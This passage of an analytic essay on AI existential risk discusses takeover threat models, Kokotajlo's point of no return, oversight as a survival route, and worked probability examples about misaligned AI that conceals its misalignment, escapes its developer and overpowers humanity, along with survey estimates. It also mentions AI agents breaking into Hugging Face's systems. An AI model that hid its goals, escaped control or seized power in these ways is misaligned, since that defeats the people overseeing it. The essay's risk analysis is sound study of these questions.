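People can miss the danger even when no single system has a hidden fault. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts an overt AI takeover with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. For decades banks kept smaller cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so the shortages didn't cause failures or lead to stricter rules. Each bank's troubles looked manageable while the whole system became fragile. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used stress tests, which simulate a shock to see what would break, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers need something similar for AI's effects on society.

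Correction can also fail when knowledge, ability and willingness all exist, because the same people need to have all three. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's early evidence never reached the people who needed it. In a larger case, engineers might know about a fault that only the board could fix, and the board might refuse to act unless a government forced every company to do the same.

### The point of no return

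It can also become too late for correction long before the harm occurs. In his 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people planning to reduce the risk should care about the day they lose the ability to significantly reduce it. AIs might take political control only years later.

Suppose that AI gradually takes over a country's power stations, and that after t years it would take t/2 years to train enough people to run them again. If the AI is going to cut off the power in year 9, people can avoid the disaster only by starting at a time when

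t + t/2 ≤ 9, which means t ≤ 6.

The point of no return is year 6. An engineer who discovers the fault in year 7 may know exactly what will happen and have everybody's support, but the new operators won't be ready until halfway through year 10. Before year 6, correction fails because people don't know about the fault or won't act, but after that they no longer have time, even though the lights are still on.

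Kokotajlo gives three examples, which happen to match the three ways correction fails. In the first, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to build and release their own, so people can't act in time. In the second, weaker AIs are making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has left public debate so tribal that companies and governments can't recognise the danger. No AI has escaped or defeated anybody in these examples, though Kokotajlo expects a takeover to follow.

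A single date is a simplification. Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose their influence over several years and may already have begun to lose it. The date also depends on whose influence counts. He is thinking of people who work on AI risk, who could lose any hope of changing the outcome while a president could still change it. A claim about what catastrophe requires should use the last date on which anybody could have prevented it.

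### Is this just another way of saying "catastrophe"?

Failed correction is almost logically necessary for catastrophe, so calling it a condition may seem uninformative, like saying that an illness is fatal only if the patient doesn't recover.

The objection is right that knowing only that correction must fail doesn't help anyone predict anything. But asking why it fails is useful, because different causes need different remedies. The same is true when a patient dies. An undiagnosed illness calls for better tests, an untreatable one for new drugs, and a refused treatment for better conversations with patients. Similarly, a country that doesn't know its AI is faulty needs better monitoring. A country that can't act on the fault needs working off switches and people who can do without the AI, and one that won't act may need a treaty.

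An account of an AI catastrophe is incomplete unless it explains why people failed to stop the AI. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why they would fail if the AI didn't seek power, so anyone who thinks such a catastrophe is possible needs to explain this. It isn't enough to say that society depends on the AI. The explanation has to specify who would have noticed the problem, what they could have done, and why they didn't do it before it was too late. People can check parts of the explanation in advance, for example by testing whether a hospital can run without its AI or whether a company pauses after a warning.

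The condition doesn't settle the case of a handover that people knowingly choose and never regret, since they have nothing they want to correct.

### What survival requires

Claims about the conditions for catastrophe imply claims about the conditions for survival. If misalignment is strictly necessary for catastrophe, then alignment alone is enough for survival. If failing to align AI is enough for catastrophe, then alignment is necessary for survival.

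*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, approaches the subject from the survival side. It describes four ways humanity could last for thousands of years:

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
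- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of doing so.

On this model, humanity is destroyed only if all four of these fail. Alignment here is quite undemanding, since AIs that cared only about obscure mathematics and ignored people would count as aligned. But an AI that faithfully helped a terrorist destroy humanity wouldn't, even though it is aligned with its user.

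Oversight is the story closest to correction, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that it can last. It relies on fallible parts, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and it has to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Success can also weaken it, because developers who have a safe system tend to build a more powerful one. In a scenario set in 2030, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. The city's destruction might have led people to ban further research. Without it, nobody does, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

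They conclude that people who want a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for it, though they don't suggest causing any. Vredenburgh replies that this works less well for accumulative risks, because a system can withstand shocks until it is close to collapse, so there may never be an accident they can use. Caution also works less well against these risks, because each new use of AI adds so little risk that a government judging them one at a time could sensibly approve them all. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each approval also makes the next one more likely, and that a careful government should take this into account.

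Dung objects that the four stories may leave something out. There could be many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned and outside anyone's control, that stop one another from taking over. Humanity would then survive without a plateau, alignment or oversight in any normal sense. Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "anything else" wouldn't help, because nobody can judge its likelihood without some idea of what it contains. Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AIs as a fifth story, but doubt that they have missed much else.

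Nate Soares is much more pessimistic in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he lists what has to go right. At least one leading developer needs a workable plan for using AI to make the world safe, and enough time to carry it out without interference from rivals or governments. Researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the staff who spot warning signs may need a lot of influence over their colleagues. Many of these conditions require a single organisation to know what it needs to do, and to be able and willing to do it.

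Soares admits that the items aren't all strictly necessary, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He also accepts that they tend to succeed or fail together, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one would probably manage others. But he doesn't expect that competence, and cites the US government's ban on private testing early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

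His list and the four survival stories seem to contradict each other, since the list makes survival depend on many successes, while any one of the four stories would be enough. Much of the difference comes from Soares treating it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A reader posting as titotal pointed out that he assumes this without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. AlphaGo Zero, for example, surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and lets a machine play millions of practice games, while an AI fighting humanity would need factories and electricity, and might get only one attempt. If people could defeat an early rogue AI, they could fail at several items on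 Soares's list and still survive.

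## Does a shorter chain make catastrophe more probable?

Removing a condition from an event never makes the event less probable. For instance, there are at least as many flats with two bedrooms as flats with two bedrooms and a balcony. Readers might therefore conclude that if AI could cause a catastrophe without hiding, escaping or overpowering anyone, a catastrophe is more probable than the takeover chain suggests.

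But the rule helps only if what remains is still a catastrophe. Suppose a burglar uses a ladder to climb through an open upstairs window. The ladder isn't necessary for burglary, because burglars can get in other ways. But removing the ladder from the story leaves only an open upstairs window, which is common and usually harmless. A burglar without a ladder needs another way in, such as a key to the front door, so the extra risk depends on how many burglars have keys.

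In the same way, an AI that doesn't escape usually needs a substitute for escape, and the substitute has a probability of its own.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company is using a capable misaligned AI. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) There is a 50% chance that the AI conceals its misalignment. If it does, there is a 40% chance that it also escapes, and if it does both, there is a 30% chance that it overpowers humanity. The probability of the full takeover chain is

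0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

This multiplication doesn't assume that the links are independent. It only requires each figure to be right for cases in which the earlier links have already happened. Suppose that AIs that conceal their misalignment escape 40% of the time, while openly misaligned ones escape only 10% of the time because people watch them more closely. Half of the AIs are of each kind, so 25% of them escape overall. Someone who used that average would get

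0.5 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.0375,

which is more than a third too low.

Now suppose somebody notices that escape isn't necessary and crosses it out:

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Removing escape from the chain raises the risk from 6% to 15% only if the chance that the AI overpowers humanity stays at 30%. That 30% was for an AI that had already escaped. An AI that still runs on its developer's servers probably has fewer resources, and people can turn it off, so its chance of overpowering humanity needs a separate estimate.

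In this example, 60% of the AIs that conceal their misalignment don't escape. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people give such an AI real authority over something dangerous. If they do, there is a 20% chance that they fail to correct it in time:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03.

So an AI that hides its misalignment but doesn't escape causes a catastrophe 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2), compared with 30% for one that escapes. Removing the escape step from the chain meant assuming that the two were equally dangerous.

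The other half of the AIs are openly misaligned. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people keep using such an AI anyway, and a 10% chance that they then fail to correct it in time:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015.

Adding the three routes gives

0.06 + 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

The routes with missing links therefore add 4.5 percentage points to the original 6%, half as much as removing escape from the chain added. The total still leaves out some routes, such as an openly misaligned AI that escapes before people can withdraw it.

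The estimate rose because the first version left out some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, not because the world became more dangerous. Someone who started with an estimate for AI catastrophe as a whole might already have included them, and would then have no reason to raise their estimate.

### Which numbers matter

The evidence about whether people would keep using an AI they know is misaligned is mixed, so the 30% could easily be wrong. This is how the total changes if we vary that figure and the chance that correction then fails:

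| People keep using an openly misaligned AI | Correction then fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 12% |
| 100% | 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 50% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 24% |

Even if people always kept using the AI, the total would rise only to 14%, because people who know about the fault usually correct it in time. If correction fails half the time, continued use becomes much more dangerous. The chances of continued use and of failed correction would probably rise together, since a company under too much pressure from rivals to withdraw an AI may also be under too much pressure to repair it slowly and carefully. Evidence that people would tolerate misalignment is therefore most worrying when it is also evidence that they would not fix it.

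The example also shows why a link can be worth blocking even if it isn't necessary. Suppose that security engineers make escape impossible. All the AIs that conceal their misalignment then stay where they are, and the total becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.015 = 0.065.

The engineers have eliminated a route with a probability of 6%, but the total probability of catastrophe has fallen by only 4 percentage points, because some of the AIs that would have escaped instead cause a catastrophe from inside the company. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but we have to look at the alternatives before we can say how much safer the world is.

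Preventing concealment would help even more. In this example, 18% of the AIs that conceal their misalignment cause a catastrophe, compared with 3% of the openly misaligned ones. If every misaligned AI were open about it, and people could correct the additional open ones as easily as the rest, the overall rate would fall from 10.5% to 3%. It would fall to zero only if concealment were strictly necessary for a catastrophe.

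### When routes overlap

We can add the probabilities of the three routes in the example because no case belongs to more than one. An AI either conceals its misalignment or doesn't, and if it does, it either escapes or doesn't. But most lists of possible AI disasters include outcomes that can occur together. For example, adding the probabilities of the families of bad outcomes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* would count some futures more than once.

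When two routes overlap, we have to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that people permanently lose their influence through a gradual handover, an 8% chance that an AI seizes power by force, and a 3% chance that both happen. The chance of at least one is

10% + 8% − 3% = 15%.

Even without knowing the size of the overlap, we could say that the total lies between 10% and 18%. It is 10% if every seizure of power happens in a world that also has a gradual handover, and 18% if the two never happen together. If they were independent, the total would be 17.2%, but this is probably too high, because an AI could more easily seize power in a society that already depends on AI for its electricity and weapons.

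Another solution is to classify each case by the route that reached the point of no return first. If people permanently lost control of their power stations in a gradual handover, and an AI used the stations against them ten years later, the case would count only as a gradual handover. We could then add the routes' probabilities without counting any case twice.

Expert estimates can overlap a great deal. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm. They gave each of 24 risks a chance of more than 5%, even if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Adding these figures would give more than

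24 × 5% = 120%,

which is impossible for events that exclude one another. The experts put several risks above 10%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe must be above 10% too, but these figures can't tell us how far above.

Making one route to catastrophe less likely can also make another more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably use an advanced AI to set up a dictatorship unless the AI does what they want. Catastrophic misuse therefore seems to require an AI that is at least fairly well aligned with its user, so better alignment may reduce the risk from misaligned AI while increasing the risk from misuse.

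Suppose there is a 40% chance that a powerful AI is misaligned, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 10.5%, as in the example. If it is aligned with its user, there is a 5% risk of catastrophic misuse. The total is

0.4 × 0.105 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.072.

If researchers halve the chance of misalignment, it becomes

0.2 × 0.105 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.061.

The total risk falls by 1.1 percentage points, although the risk from misalignment falls by 2.1. If the risk of misuse were 15% instead of 5%, better alignment would raise the total from 13.2% to 14.1%. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes this as a trade-off that depends on the circumstances and needs empirical study, so it is a reason to work on misuse as well as alignment.

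### Carlsmith's 5 per cent

In 2021 Carlsmith gave a probability to each of his six premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true. His figures were 65% for possibility, 80% for incentives, 40% for alignment difficulty, 65% for power-seeking, 40% for disempowerment and 95% for catastrophe. Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate above 10%. The note gives only a new total. If he had changed just the disempowerment premise, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78% to reach 10%.

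When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

The product is a lower bound because it leaves out cases that don't fit all six premises. A system might seek power without having all three of the abilities in his first premise, for example, or escape its developer's control without ever being attractive enough to deploy. He guessed that such cases would add "a percentage point or two", far less than the uncertainty in the original 5%. If he learned that one of his premises was false, he would be much less worried, at least about the next fifty years.

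The extra percentage point or two doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith left out cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power and cases in which misalignment causes a catastrophe without power-seeking.

### Counting the same route twice

Someone who accepts that the links of the takeover chain aren't necessary might raise Carlsmith's estimate. They might add 2 percentage points for AIs that people keep using despite knowing they are misaligned, 2 for groups of AIs with no single ruler, and 1 for AIs that gain power through trade. The total would be 10% instead of 5%.

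But his premises already cover all of these. His 40% for alignment difficulty includes cases where AIs deceive their testers, though he calls this a fairly specific kind of behaviour and isn't sure how common it would be. The 40% also includes cases where developers are overconfident or knowingly deploy a misaligned AI.

The disempowerment premise is even broader, because it doesn't specify a method. Its 40% estimate covers every route from misaligned power-seeking to disempowerment, including groups of AIs and peaceful trade, so adding probability for any one of them would count that route twice.

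To check whether a scenario is already in the 5%, we can ask whether all six premises are true in it. If they are, a new argument about that scenario should change one of the existing probabilities. Suppose that someone convinces us that AIs could gain power through trade more easily than we had thought, and we raise the disempowerment premise from 40% to 50%. The total becomes

0.1352 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.064, or 6.4%,

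where 0.1352 is the product of the first four premises. Even if disempowerment were certain once AIs had caused a trillion dollars of damage, the total would be only about 12.8%. An argument that merely finds more ways to get from that damage to disempowerment can't take the estimate any higher. It would also have to make an earlier premise more probable, or show that the last one is certain, which would add less than a percentage point.

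A gradual handover to AIs that do exactly what their owners want doesn't involve power-seeking caused by faulty objectives. Carlsmith's fourth premise is false in that scenario, so the scenario's probability adds to his estimate. The same is true of a catastrophe that a terrorist causes with a loyal AI.

### Fewer premises, same event

A chain can also become shorter because somebody describes it in fewer steps. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces his argument to three premises. It becomes possible to build the dangerous systems (65%), it is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is

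0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046,

which is again about 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the long version because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways things could go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The figures should agree, since all the versions describe roughly the same event. Their agreement is only a weak check, because he was already used to the six-premise version and was trying to make them match.

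For other people, the number of steps might change the answer. Suppose that an event requires ten steps, and each has a 99% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened. The event has a probability of about 90%. Someone who is reluctant to give any step more than 90% would get

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

People call this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can also commit it by failing to properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so giving the later ones probabilities that are too low. If a forecaster makes these mistakes, using fewer premises can make the estimate higher and more accurate, though the danger itself is the same. Soares argues that survival requires many things to go right. This raises a related worry, because dividing survival into steps could make survival look improbable instead.

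Carlsmith points out that using fewer steps can also mislead, because it can hide necessary conditions. A person who is asked directly whether AI will take over the world may picture one vivid story and forget how many things have to happen for it to come true.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the same six premises. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares their figures with his original ones:

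| Premise | Original estimate, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The two sides' estimates of the chance that misaligned AI will do serious damage are closer than their totals. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that power-seeking AIs cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is about 13.5% on the original figures and 10.4% on the superforecasters'. The biggest disagreement is about whether such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, to which the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance.

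This is also the premise that covers most of the alternative routes. If the superforecasters were thinking mainly of an AI that escapes and defeats humanity in a fight, their 5% may be too low, because they left out AIs that gain power through trade or human tolerance. But they may have considered all of these routes and still expected people to respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage. We can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right.

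They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to forecasters on this premise because he regards it as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. Overall, the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he didn't move far towards theirs because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such long-term questions.

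Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives about 0.2%, although their overall estimate was 1%. This can happen because each figure in the table is a median, the middle answer from a group. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives them 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own figures gives 9%, 9% and 1%, and the median of those is 9%.

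Good Judgment also asked a broader question that didn't mention the six premises. If human-level AI exists by 2070, how likely is it that losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200? The superforecasters answered 6%. They put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at 40%, which together implies a risk of

0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

That is more than their 1% for the six premises, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the broader question and how much from the extra 130 years.

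Both sets of premise estimates predate the AI agents that write most of Anthropic's code and the ones that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anyone estimating the first four premises today should take such evidence into account.

### Estimates by route

To find out how much each route contributes, we would need forecasters to give each one a separate probability. The closest attempt is now quite old. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. The researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the chance that each of these scenarios was responsible:

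- a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world;
- many AIs accidentally learn to seek influence, and people go extinct or lose all influence;
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence;
- AI makes a war between humans much worse;
- people deliberately misuse AI.

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for the option covering any other scenario. The single hostile AI, which is closest to the takeover chain, was therefore only one of several scenarios with similar medians. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined probability of 50%.

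The researchers disagreed a lot, despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of the researchers gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less each. They weren't confident in their answers either, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

Clarke and colleagues tried to prevent some double counting. The scenario about easily measured goals excluded cases that also fitted either of the first two, and misuse excluded wars that wouldn't have happened without AI. They later accepted that the scenarios still overlapped. Their definition of an existential catastrophe was also broad. In a discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader objected that the definition combined using AI too much with using it too little, because it included futures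 in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that humanity never comes close to its potential. One co-author accepted that this was unclear, but doubted that it had affected the results much.

The answers are also shares of the total risk, so a scenario's share can change even if the risk from it stays the same. Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 10% and attributes 12% of it to a single hostile AI, which makes the risk from that scenario 1.2%. If she then discovers a new scenario that adds 2 percentage points to the total, the hostile AI's share falls to 10%, but its risk is still 1.2%. In the survey, 69% of researchers said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since they started in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the researchers now expected other scenarios to happen first, rather than because they found this one less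 plausible.

Newer surveys estimate the overall risk, but they don't divide it between the routes. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the median was 25% and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who choose to work on this risk are more likely to think it is high, so these figures don't represent experts in general.

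About 73% of the same people wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to take over, while the average response leaned slightly towards fewer resources for work on takeovers by misaligned AI. They may have thought that too few people were working on human takeovers, rather than that such takeovers were more probable.

IST's 2026 survey of people who work in national security, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, found that 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. A third expected AI to be beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Such a loss of control could permanently disempower humanity without killing anyone, so we can infer little about one answer from the other.

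The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a stricter threshold, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. Forecasters thought rapid progress would make it roughly five times as probable. These figures are much lower than the 25% from the AI safety meeting, but that estimate also included disempowerment.

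The institute also asked what would cause harmful AI-related events. The most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons. An error in a power grid doesn't require concealment, escape or a struggle for control, but it would have to spread extraordinarily far to kill a tenth of humanity.
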